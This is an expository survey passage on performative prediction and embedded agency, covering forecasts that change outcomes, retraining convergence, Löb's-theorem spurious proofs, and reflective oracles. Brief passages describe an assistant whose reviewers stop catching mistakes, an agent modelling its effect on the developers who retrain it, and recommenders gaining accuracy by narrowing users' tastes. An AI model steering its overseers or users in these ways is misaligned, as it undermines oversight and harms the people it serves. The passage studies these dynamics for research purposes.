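Philosophers have also argued about whether only people can defeat a forecast. In 1956 Adolf Grünbaum described a computer that predicts that a missile will miss its target and sends it a correction, so that the missile hits. Roger Buck replied that the missile follows orders rather than acting on a belief. Harel partly agrees with both. Only agents that act on beliefs to reach their goals can defeat a forecast in Harel's sense. People are the only such agents we know of at present, but advanced AI systems could in principle be others. The forecast itself can be about anything. For example, scientists once expected the snow leopard to die out soon, and conservation work in response to that forecast helped to stabilise its numbers.

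For forecasting, the question of belief seems to matter less than these philosophers thought. If a trading program sells whenever an analyst publishes a high price forecast, the analyst has the same problem whether or not the program believes anything. What counts is the shape of R. (A predictor that belongs to the world it predicts also faces logical limits, whatever the shape of R.)

### What randomised forecasts can rescue

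A forecaster can do a little better by randomizing. Suppose the contrarian's friend announces 49% on a random half of nights and 51% on the rest. The contrarian goes out after every 49% and stays in after every 51%, so she goes out on half the nights, which matches the average forecast of 50%. Someone who treats 49% and 51% as the same number would find the forecasts well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as forecast.

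Perdomo proved a general version of this. Let x be what the forecaster knows about a person, p the forecast and y the outcome, and choose a set of tests c(x, p). A test might pick out smokers, or forecasts near 30%. The forecasts pass if

the average of c(x, p) · (y − p) is close to 0

for every test in the set. If the only test is the constant 1, forecasts need only match outcomes on average. With more tests, they must also be right for smokers, for forecasts near 30%, and so on. Perdomo showed that a randomised predictor can pass large sets of such tests however people react to the forecasts, even if R jumps, provided that outcomes stay within fixed limits and that the forecasts do not change the features x.

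The forecaster can build the predictor without knowing R. The forecaster makes n forecasts one after another, using an algorithm that adjusts its rule after each outcome to keep the tests close to balanced, and then picks one of the n past rules at random for each new person. The error on the tests shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data.

Calibration is a weak standard. The contrarian's friend is well calibrated but still cannot announce in advance what the contrarian will do on any particular night. Yet an onlooker who notices whether the announced forecast is 49% or 51% can predict the contrarian's choice perfectly by expecting the opposite of what the forecast favors.

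In a worse case, a calibrated forecast has the highest possible error. Suppose depositors follow forecasts exactly, so that announcing a probability p of a bank run makes p the actual probability. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated. If we score forecasts by (y − p)², where y is 1 for a run and 0 otherwise, the average error is p(1 − p), or 0.25 at p = 0.5. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would both have had no error. Perdomo proved that this can happen even to a forecaster who passes every bounded test. The forecaster's records would look excellent and would not show that a different forecast would have been more accurate. Nor would they show that a forecast of 1, though perfectly accurate, ruins the bank, which matters once a predictor can choose among several true forecasts.

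### Models that change their own data

The 1954 papers dealt with one public forecast of one total. A bank's model instead makes a separate prediction for each borrower, and each prediction can affect that borrower. The 2020 framework of Perdomo and colleagues covers such cases with what they call a distribution map, D(θ), the distribution that depends on the model in use.

To measure how strongly people react, the framework uses a number called the sensitivity, ε. A map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

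W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

On the left-hand side, W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. If each distribution were a pile of sand, W would be the smallest average distance someone would have to move the sand to turn one pile into the other. The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two models' parameters, and ε = 0 means that nobody reacts to the model.

Here is an invented example. A video site predicts how many hours a week a new user will watch. To keep things simple, it makes the same prediction θ for everyone, somewhere between 0 and 5, and fills each user's queue to match. Longer queues lead people to watch more, and also make users a little more alike:

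- mean hours watched = 1 + 0.5θ
- variance of hours watched = 1 − 0.1θ

The site scores its predictions by squared error, (y − θ)². For any fixed group of users, the best single prediction is their mean. If the site retrains by fitting θ to its latest users, each new prediction is therefore 1 plus half the current one. Starting from 0, it predicts 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and converges to θ = 2. At that point retraining no longer changes the prediction, because users who get a two-hour queue watch two hours on average.

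A model like this is *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because those data never give a reason to change the model.

### When retraining settles down

Engineers commonly deal with changing data by retraining, so it is useful to know when this works. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues needs two more numbers, both about the slope of the loss ℓ(θ; z), meaning how fast the loss changes as θ changes:

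- γ (strong convexity): moving θ by one unit changes the slope by *at least* γ. A large γ means a steep-sided bowl with a clear lowest point.
- β (smoothness): moving a data point z by one unit changes the slope by *at most* β.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and after k rounds

distance from the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × the starting distance

The proof tracks how one round of retraining changes the distance between two models. Suppose the site could use either θ or φ. By the definition of sensitivity, the two resulting sets of data differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and φ. That difference changes the average slope of the loss by at most β times as much. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, a change in its slope moves its lowest point by at most 1/γ times that amount. Retraining therefore turns two models a distance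 d apart into two at most (εβ/γ)·d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings all possible models closer together, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem they converge to one point.

For squared error as the video site uses it, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem requires a sensitivity below 1. The site's sensitivity is about 0.5 if the distribution keeps the same shape, and the distance from θ = 2 does halve each round. The app at the stadium had a sensitivity of 1.5 near its true forecast, and its corrections moved the forecast further from the true one.

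The condition ensures convergence, but retraining can also converge without it. If a longer queue changed the spread of viewing hours but not the mean, the site would settle after one round however large the sensitivity was. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped. Ordinary convexity, which allows a flat minimum, is not enough. The loss functions of neural networks are usually not even convex, so the theorem does not cover them directly, though *When Predictions Shape Reality* reports a later result that extends convergence to some neural networks.

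Developers also choose whether to release a new model after every new observation or collect many observations first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that frequent releases work well when people react weakly to the model, while waiting works better when they react strongly. Waiting also means fewer releases but requires more data.

### Learning and steering

A stable model need not be the most accurate one the site could have. If the site uses θ and people respond, its average error is the variance plus the square of the amount by which θ misses the mean:

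error(θ) = (1 − 0.1θ) + (1 + 0.5θ − θ)² = 1 − 0.1θ + (1 − 0.5θ)²

The error is 0.80 at the stable model, θ = 2. But the formula has its minimum at θ = 2.2, where the error is 0.78 + 0.01 = 0.79. That model is *performatively optimal*, which means that no other model has a lower error when each model's effects on people are included.

The optimal model's prediction is slightly too high on average, since users who get a queue of 2.2 hours watch 2.1 hours. The longer queue still reduces the overall error because it makes users' viewing times more alike and so easier to predict. If the variance stayed at 1 for every queue length, the optimal model and the stable one would both be θ = 2.

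Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a new model θ, released while an old model φ is in use, into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is how well the new model fits people as they are now. Lowering it is ordinary *learning*. The part in brackets is the change in error that comes from the change in people, and lowering that is *steering*. For the video site, moving from 2 to 2.2 gives these errors:

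| Prediction | Error on users as they are at θ = 2 | Error after users respond |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| θ = 2.2 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

On learning alone, the new model's error is 0.04 higher. Steering then lowers the error by 0.05, of which 0.03 comes from average viewing moving towards the prediction and 0.02 from users varying less. An engineer who looks only at the final column sees a slightly better model, but the improvement comes entirely from changes in the users.

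The difference is tiny here because I chose mild numbers. In the bank-run example, a stable forecast had an error of 0.25, while the optimal forecast had none. In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

An engineer can also check stability much more easily than optimality. To check stability, the engineer collects data from the site's current users and sees whether any other prediction would fit them better. To check optimality, the engineer needs to know how users would behave under models the site has never used. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to find out, such as trying a spread of models, fitting an estimate of D to the results, and choosing the model with the lowest estimated error. It also reports bounds on how far such a choice can fall short when the estimate of D is wrong.

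This distinction hardly arose in the 1954 setting because a true forecast left no error to reduce. It arises in machine learning because models are limited and people vary, so even a stable model keeps making errors. Changing the people is one way to reduce those errors.

### People who change gradually

So far, people respond to a new model completely and at once, and they forget any earlier one. For drivers with a navigation app, this may be nearly true within hours. Loan applicants may need years to learn how a lender's model treats them. Kehrenberg and colleagues survey extensions that give the population a memory. These replace D(θ) with a *transition map*, Tr(θ, Q), which gives the next distribution from the current model θ and the current distribution Q. In one simple version, a fraction λ of people stay as they were in each period and the rest respond:

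Tr(θ, Q) = λQ + (1 − λ)D(θ)

Suppose 80% of the video site's users keep their old habits each month, and that the average user watches 1 hour a week when the site switches to a prediction of 2. The average will eventually rise to 2 hours, but it will be only 1.2 after one month and about 1.49 after three. A developer who tests the change for a month will measure a fifth of its eventual effect.

Gradual change also slows retraining. If the site fits its prediction to the latest average every month, the prediction still ends up at 2, but the gap shrinks by 10% a month instead of 50%. But slow responses can also make an unstable loop settle. If only a fifth of the drivers at the stadium reconsidered their route each night, the app's repeated correction would settle at 0.48, because each night's swing would be much smaller.

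When the population has memory, stability requires two conditions. The population must have stopped changing while the model is in use, and the model must be the best fit to that settled population. An engineer who checks only the second condition could mistake a slow drift for a stable state. For example, in the month after a release, a model can fit its current users well even though those users are still changing.

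Other extensions are more relevant to the people who direct AI. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work by Góis and colleagues in which people lose trust in a model after inaccurate predictions, so its later predictions affect them differently. Mandal and colleagues extended the framework to reinforcement learning, where repeated retraining still reaches a stable policy if the transition rule changes only moderately from one policy to the next. Bertrand and colleagues found that retraining generative models partly on their own output converges if the share of that output in the new training data is small enough.

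These results suggest that if developers retrain the assistant on approved answers, and reviewers adjust their checking to its record, the loop may settle down, provided that the reviewers do not react too strongly. But the reviewers could still catch hardly any mistakes once it settles. Developers could conclude from the convergence only that the assistant fits the approvals it receives.

### Evidence from real deployments

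Researchers have good reason to think that predictions affect outcomes in practice. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, cites research on resuscitation in which forecasts of a patient's chances influenced whether the patient survived. A doctor who expects a patient to die may withdraw treatment, and the prediction then appears correct in the records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* points to evidence that the property company Zillow's house-price estimates affect sale prices, and to many studies in which high expectations improve performance in schools, sports and workplaces.

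There is much less evidence on the mathematical framework itself. To test it properly, researchers would have to release many different models and record how people responded to each. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of nobody who has collected a distribution map this way. Doing so would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical, and the results would cover only the models tested. Most experiments instead take a fixed set of real data and add an invented rule for how people react, often one in which they spend effort or money changing their features to get a better decision. Such experiments can confirm that an algorithm works when people follow the rule, but not that people do follow it. The few studies with real data on the effects of predictions mostly concern cases in which predictions change outcomes but not the recorded features, as when a school gives extra help to pupils whom a model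 marks as unlikely to graduate.

We know that ε is above zero in medicine and schooling, but hardly anyone has measured it. We mostly don't know whether real systems satisfy ε < γ/β.

Ordinary records often cannot answer it either. Suppose a model always predicts 2x for a person with feature x, and that the true rule is

outcome = x + 0.5 × prediction

Every outcome is then 2x. An analyst's theory that predictions have no effect and the outcome is always 2x fits the records just as well as the true rule. The two give different outcomes only when the developers release a different model. If the new model predicts x, the outcome is 1.5x under the true rule, but the analyst still expects 2x.

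*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* works out how large this error is. If each prediction moves the outcome by α times its own value, and the analyst ignores this, the extra squared error under a new model is

α² × the average squared difference between the new and old predictions

With α = 0.5, the extra error is only 0.01 when the predictions differ by 0.2, but it grows quickly with the difference and reaches 1 when they differ by 2.

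The paper also finds three situations in which records can be enough, provided the developers stored the predictions along with the outcomes. In the first, the old model had some randomness, so similar people received different predictions. In the second, the model gave only a few distinct predictions, such as "high risk" and "low risk", so analysts can separate the jump at the cut-off from the smooth effect of the features. In the third, the model was much more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes.

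Even good records cover only people who have used the system. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how far developers can draw conclusions about future users from existing ones when both react to the predictions. In the worst case they consider, existing users behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate in the data but is wrong about the wider population. They prove limits on the resulting error and illustrate them with data on assigning people to job training. They also find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. However, retraining on data that the model has already distorted can sometimes improve the guarantees for new users.

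## Agents that must predict themselves

An agent that must predict its own choices is part of what it predicts, unlike a forecaster who studies drivers or borrowers. Philosophers debating free will in the 1960s worked on a version of this problem. They asked whether someone with perfect knowledge of physics and of a person's brain could always predict what that person would choose.

### Limits on predicting a choice

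In *Man as a Mechanism*, a talk on brain science and Christian belief, MacKay (1960) imagines a scientist who reads the state of your brain and writes it down for you. A note about the part that regulates your metabolism stays true after you read it. Reading a note about your breathing may excite you and change the rate, but the scientist can allow for this by writing down the rate you will have after reading. If the note describes the part of your brain that will take it in, however, believing the note would make it out of date. MacKay argues that the scientist cannot allow for this effect, because your brain would already have to be in the state that the note is supposed to produce.

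MacKay called such a choice logically indeterminate for the person making it. The scientist's description can be correct as long as you never see it, but according to this argument, no description can exist that you too would be right to believe.

MacKay's argument has a gap. Like the note about your breathing, a note can describe your brain as it will be after you read it without contradiction. Whether a true note of this kind exists depends on how your brain responds to reading it. MacKay shows at most that a description that is true before its subject learns of it may stop being true once the subject believes it.

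Secrecy was also the way out of Morgenstern's objection to forecasting. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tries to block it. A predictor P has some information I and tries to infer from it which option a person C will choose. Scriven assumes that

- C chooses rationally and is able to take any of the options;
- C wants to prove P wrong, and wants this more than any particular option;
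- C knows that I is P's information, and has time to work out what follows from it.

For the second condition, suppose C values tea at 8 and coffee at 5, and gains 4 from surprising P. A surprising coffee is then worth 9, more than the expected tea. In general, the gain from surprise has to exceed the difference between the best and worst options.

If I implies that C will have tea, C can work this out and will order coffee, so the forecast is false. The same goes for coffee. I therefore implies either a false forecast or none. C is harder to predict than the contrarian who must first hear what her friend expects, because P never has to announce anything.

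Scriven's result covers only a predictor with no private information. If P knows a relevant fact that C doesn't, P may succeed until C learns it. If C has only two options, it also can't defeat two predictors who disagree, since one of them will be right.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven had tacitly assumed that a predictor, P, and an agent trying to defy the prediction, C, could both have enough computing power to finish their reasoning. Each has to reconstruct the other's reasoning, which includes the other's model of them. Suppose each needs at least one step more than the other uses. If C takes 1,000 steps, P needs 1,001, and then C would need 1,002, so they cannot both finish. If C has to stop at 1,000 steps, a P with more can predict C, but if P has to stop first, C avoids being predicted.

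Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is some possible person it cannot predict, but they reject Scriven's stronger conclusion that some possible person could defeat every predictor. An avoider with no limits would defeat every predictor, but if the predictor were also unlimited, both would have to calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson deny anyone could do even in principle.

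An agent that simulates itself to find out what it will choose has the same computing power as the agent it simulates. Unless it found a shortcut, the simulation would take at least as long as making the choice.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves a limit that needs neither a contrary person nor a shortage of computing power. It applies to any *inference device*, which may be a person, a computer or the two together. The device has a setup X, such as the question someone puts to it, and a conclusion Y, its answer of yes or no. Both are facts about the history u of the universe that contains the device. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is some setup x such that

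whenever X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ

In words, someone can ask whether Γ has a given value and be guaranteed a right answer.

No device can infer everything. For example, a device cannot correctly answer whether the answer it is about to give will be "no". "Yes" is wrong because the answer was not "no", and "no" is wrong because it was. This would be true even in a finite, deterministic universe, and even for a computer more powerful than physics allows. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, attributes the limit solely to the device being part of the universe it describes.

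A second theorem concerns two devices, Alice and Bob, that we can question independently. We ask Bob whether Alice will answer "yes", and we ask Alice whether Bob will answer "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right. Two independent devices can therefore never both be guaranteed to predict each other. In any group of such devices, at most one can infer all the others.

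These theorems rule out a guarantee that a device's predictions will always be correct. They do not show that a device will ever be wrong about the weather, or about most of its own behaviour, and a second device may well predict the answer that the first cannot. Wolpert also rejects an informal claim by earlier writers that no prediction about a person can account for the effect of that person learning it. He points out that adaptive control theory already deals with such effects. The same objection applies to the stronger part of MacKay's argument.

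### AIXI and the embedded agent

The best-known ideal agent in AI theory avoids these difficulties by standing outside its world. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 and called it AIXI. It considers every computer program q that could be its environment, meaning a program that takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards. Each program starts with the weight

2^(−length of q in bits)

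so a program of 12 bits gets a quarter of the weight of one with 10. AIXI discards the programs whose output disagrees with what it has seen so far. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the programs that remain, on the assumption that it will also choose the best action at every later step.

This goes well beyond a Markov decision process, because a program may respond to the whole history. AIXI can handle a manager who grows wary after bad purchases, provided that some program behaves as the manager does. But AIXI has to consider infinitely many programs, and no computer can carry out its calculation. The list of programs it considers therefore does not include AIXI itself or any environment that contains an AIXI. Nor would it include a manager who worked out exactly what AIXI would do next and reacted to that.

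In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare what they call a dualistic agent to someone playing a video game. The player sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Nothing in the game can alter the player's brain, and a clever enough player could hold the whole game in mind.

A robot in a factory is an embedded agent, part of the world it reasons about. Its computer is in the factory too, where someone can unplug, copy or rewrite it. As Demski and Garrabrant describe it, such an agent has no clean boundary through which all its inputs and outputs pass. It is smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold a complete model of that environment. It can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as the things around it.

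Embedding makes even simple choices hard to describe. The video game turns each sequence of button presses into a result, so the player can compare the results and choose the best. An embedded agent will take only one action, and that action is part of the world it is trying to understand, so it is unclear what it means for the agent to ask what would happen if it did something else.

### The five-and-ten problem

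Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with about the easiest decision there could be. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. The world is a short program that pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. The agent is a program too, and each program can refer to the other's code. The agent works like this:

- Spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes $5, it gets x, and if the agent takes $10, it gets y."
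- If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
- Otherwise, take the $10.

This looks safe, since the $5 bill is never worth more. Yet if the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "there is a proof of P". The theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

If you can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then you can prove P. A consistent system of arithmetic can therefore prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can already prove. This is surprising, because the statement sounds harmless for any P.

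Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0." The argument has five steps.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds it. Because 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, an "if … then" sentence whose first part is false counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
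5. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, P is true.

Anyone who can read the two programs can prove step 5, including the agent. Löb's theorem then implies that P has a proof. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It contains no logical mistake, and P is true, but only because the agent never takes the $10. The agent goes wrong by treating a logical "if … then" as a prediction of what an action would cause. More thinking doesn't help. As with the 50% bank-run forecast, acting on the belief produces no evidence against it.

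The example depends on the agent's code, which takes $5 if it finds a proof and $10 otherwise. Suppose the agent instead looks for any proof about both options, shortest first, and takes the better option according to that proof. In this simple world it takes the $10, because the straightforward proof is very short. But if someone makes the world's program more complicated without changing the payoffs, the straightforward proof gets longer and the spurious one hardly does. The agent may then find the spurious proof first.

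Agents that use probabilities run into a different obstacle. They usually judge an action by conditioning on it:

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) ÷ P(action)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is 0. The formula for what it would get from taking the $5 is then 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

Hardware can fail, so no real agent is ever quite certain what it will do. This removes the zero probability but may create a worse problem. Say a robot always takes the left path, except that once in a million trips a cosmic ray damages its circuits and it goes right. It goes right only when damaged, so given that it goes right, the probability that it is damaged is 100%. The robot therefore expects disaster on the right and keeps left. If that is its only reason for keeping left, it has never learned anything about the right path.

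The robot could instead try each path at random now and then, which is called epsilon-exploration. This lets it learn from real experience, as long as it cannot tell in advance when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant describe a case where this method still misleads. An applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer could not foresee it and might not think it worth punishing. An applicant who stole regularly would not get the job. The random trial measures the effect of an unpredictable theft, which differs from the effect of stealing regularly.

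A predictor, such as the interviewer in this example, can also influence the agent. When several forecasts would each come true if the agent heard it, the predictor can steer the agent by choosing which one to announce. The agent can partly defend itself by deciding beforehand how it will respond to each forecast.

People take the $10 without difficulty, and Demski and Garrabrant do not expect intelligent machines to turn it down. They use the problem to show that nobody has a satisfactory account of what an agent does when it considers an action it will not take.

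### Giving the agent a grain of truth

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis on some list, and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. If the prior gives the truth a probability above zero, the agent has a *grain of truth*. Without one, learning can fail. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time, and the coin is in fact fair. The agent will keep swinging between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other.

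Even then, the agent's total prediction loss is at most 3 bits more than that of any hypothesis that starts with probability 1/8, because 2³ = 8. This guarantees that the agent predicts about as well as the best hypothesis on its list, but that hypothesis may predict poorly, and the bound guarantees nothing about the agent's actions.

We can repair a list of hypotheses about a coin by adding the missing one, but when agents predict each other, filling a gap in one agent's list can create a gap in another's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two players who each have a list of policies that the other might follow. The first player works out the best response to its beliefs, and this policy may be missing from the second player's list. If we add it, the second player's beliefs change, and so may its best response, which may now be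 missing from the first player's list. The players need a list rich enough to contain the best responses of agents who use that same list.

The difficulty appears even with a single agent if it treats its own actions the same way as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that does this, which they call joint AIXI. It treats actions and observations as one long sequence and looks for programs that could have produced all of it. Its own choices come from a calculation harder than any program on its list can perform, so the list contains no correct hypothesis about them, or "grain of truth".

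Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on an almost trivial environment, where the agent presses 0 or 1 and gets a reward equal to the button it pressed. They prove that for some sequences of presses, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the whole record of correct rewards shrinks towards zero as the record grows. Ordinary AIXI assigns every such record a probability above some fixed positive number, however long the record is.

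Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol partly fixes the failure. These probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs on its list stop producing output. Once they are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment that a program can compute, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance.

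They also leave open how much the failure matters. Their proof uses the worst possible sequence of presses, which no program could generate, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed *reflective oracles* in 2015 to give agents a grain of truth about one another. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M prints 1 greater than q?", where M can itself consult the same oracle.

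Letting a machine ask an oracle about its own output seems to lead to a contradiction. The machine could ask whether its probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, printing 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random in one case. It must say yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below q, but it may give either answer if the probability is exactly q. If the contrary machine printed 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always have to say yes, so the machine would never print 1. If it printed 1 less than half the time, the oracle would always have to say no, so the machine would always print 1. The only consistent probability is exactly one half, where the oracle can say yes or no with equal probability. The oracle will still answer correctly when asked whether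 the probability is above 0.4 or above 0.6, but it cannot tell the machine which symbol it will print this time.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects. To use one, a designer replaces AIXI's list of programs with a list of machines that can consult the oracle. An agent that plans over this list can use the oracle to compare the expected rewards of its actions. The agent is then itself the kind of machine on its list, and so is any environment built from these machines and other agents like it. Each agent therefore has a grain of truth about the others, meaning that it gives some probability to how they actually behave, and there is no need to keep adding policies.

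### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI can predict other agents of its own kind, but it still treats its own actions as coming from outside the environment. A variant called Self-AIXI also learns to predict its own actions, but it keeps those beliefs separate from its beliefs about the environment. It can therefore learn about the environment from its actions only by observing their results.

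Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, remove the separation. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* have hypotheses about whole universes. Each universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its observations. If w(λ) is the agent's current weight on each universe, its overall prediction is the weighted average

ρ = Σ w(λ) · λ

The agent can use ρ to calculate how likely it is to take each action next and what it is likely to observe after each one. When it acts, it updates its weights on the action, then on what it observes.

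The main convergence result is that, given enough time, the agent's predictions about the entire future, including its own actions, come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities with probability one. The environment doesn't have to be stable, so other agents in it may keep learning and changing.

The result requires a grain of truth, meaning that ρ must give some weight to the true universe, including the agent's own way of choosing. For an agent that plans the best response to its beliefs, Meulemans and colleagues add a second condition, a *grain of uncertainty*. Under this condition, ρ must give every possible history a probability above zero, so that the agent never has to divide by zero when it considers an action. Adding one universe where everything happens at random to the list is enough to meet this condition.

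This second condition makes the calculation possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. If an agent is nearly sure that it won't take some action, it estimates the consequences from whichever unlikely universes contain that action, much as the robot judged the right-hand path by cases involving cosmic rays.

The grain of truth requirement is also stranger here than it was for the coin, because the true universe contains the agent, and the agent's behaviour depends on its prior. If designers change the prior to include the truth, they may change the agent's behaviour and therefore the truth itself. Meulemans and colleagues show that suitable priors still exist. They extend reflective oracles to agents that are part of their universe, and also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

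Accurate prediction does not imply good choices. The convergence result holds whatever policy the agent follows, so an agent that always took the $5, and correctly expected to, would satisfy it. Meulemans and colleagues prove a weaker result about behaviour. In repeated games, embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth end up close to a situation where each does the best it can *by its own beliefs*, which can be wrong about actions that nobody takes. The agents approach an equilibrium based on the real similarities between them only under further conditions.

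Some versions of the agent plan only one step ahead and rely on a forecast of their own behaviour for everything after that. As the forecast comes to include the improvement from this planning, each further step of planning adds to that improvement, and the agent gradually behaves as if it planned further and further ahead. Such an agent expects its later behaviour to change, whereas a standard planner works out a complete plan and assumes that it will carry it out.

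### Playing against a copy

Because embedded Bayesian agents update on their own actions, they can treat a choice as evidence about other agents. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each player either cooperates or defects, and the first player's rewards are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
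|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

*Causal decision theory*, one of two ways to reason about this, judges an action by what it causes. The agent's choice doesn't affect its twin's, so the twin cooperates with the same probability q whatever the agent does. Cooperating then earns 2q on average and defecting earns 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1, so defecting is better by 1 for every value of q.

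*Evidential decision theory* judges an action by the outcome an agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. If the twin makes the same choice with probability p, cooperating earns an expected 2p and defecting earns p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. Cooperating is better whenever p is above 0.75. Against an exact copy, p is 1, so the agent cooperates because cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

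The same reasoning works without an exact copy. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two universes. In one, it and its partner each cooperate with probability 0.9, perhaps because both are versions of the same model. In the other, each cooperates with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, its weight on the first universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and it expects its partner to cooperate with probability

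0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If it defects, that probability is only 0.18. Cooperating is therefore worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36. The agent's move gives it evidence about which universe it is in but has no effect on its partner.

This depends on the prior. Had the agent thought that its own type and its partner's type were unrelated, it would have learned nothing about its partner from its own move, and it would have defected. Meulemans and colleagues prove in general that an embedded agent whose beliefs about itself and its environment are independent acts like an ordinary one. They also argue that the beliefs should usually be linked, because AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, and a universe that uses one design for many agents takes a shorter program to describe than one in which every agent is different.

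Philosophers have argued over the two decision theories since the 1970s. Causal theorists say that the agent gives up a reward of 1, whatever its twin does. Evidential theorists answer that two agents who reason causally get 1 each, while two who reason evidentially get 2 each. But evidential reasoning also seems to lead to mistakes, as with the robot that keeps left because going right would be a sign of damage.

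Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because current AI models already estimate conditional probabilities. These are reasons to study the rule, but they don't establish which rule is right. An agent using the evidential rule will cooperate with partners who defect if it overestimates how much they resemble it.

### From ideal agents to real ones

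Nobody can build any of these agents. The nearest approach is a reflective oracle that is limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answers and will eventually reach the right ones, though it cannot detect when it has. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as a real advance on AIXI, which nobody has shown to be limit-computable. They also call reflective AIXI's unlimited computing power a serious limitation, which leaves it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

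These constructions show that agents can predict themselves and each other without contradiction, though Scriven's and Wolpert's arguments might suggest otherwise. Reflective oracles give consistent probabilities even for a machine programmed to defy them. This doesn't conflict with Wolpert's theorems, which concern guaranteed answers to yes-or-no questions.

The convergence result gives much less reason to expect that a real agent will predict itself well. A real agent is smaller than its environment and almost certainly can't represent the true universe, in which case the result doesn't apply. Even where it does apply, the bound on the agent's errors depends on the weight the agent initially gave the true universe, which would be tiny for a universe as complicated as ours.

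Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance between their agents and today's language-model agents, which also predict actions and observations in a single sequence, but the resemblance is mostly in form. A language model learns its probabilities from a finite amount of text, and its developers then train it to earn rewards, which changes the behaviour it would have to predict. Researchers would have to measure whether it can foresee its own choices, for instance by asking it what it would do in a hundred situations and then putting it in them.

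In principle, a hypothesis about a whole universe can also cover the developers who will retrain the agent, so the consequences of each action include the agent's effect on them.

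## Learning systems that gain by changing people

An agent that models its developers could work out how its actions will change them, but a learning system can gain by changing people without any such reasoning. Suppose a news site trains a program to predict which article each reader will click, and the program also chooses the article at the top of the page. Its accuracy rises if it learns readers' tastes, but also if its choices narrow those tastes or if readers with unusual tastes leave.

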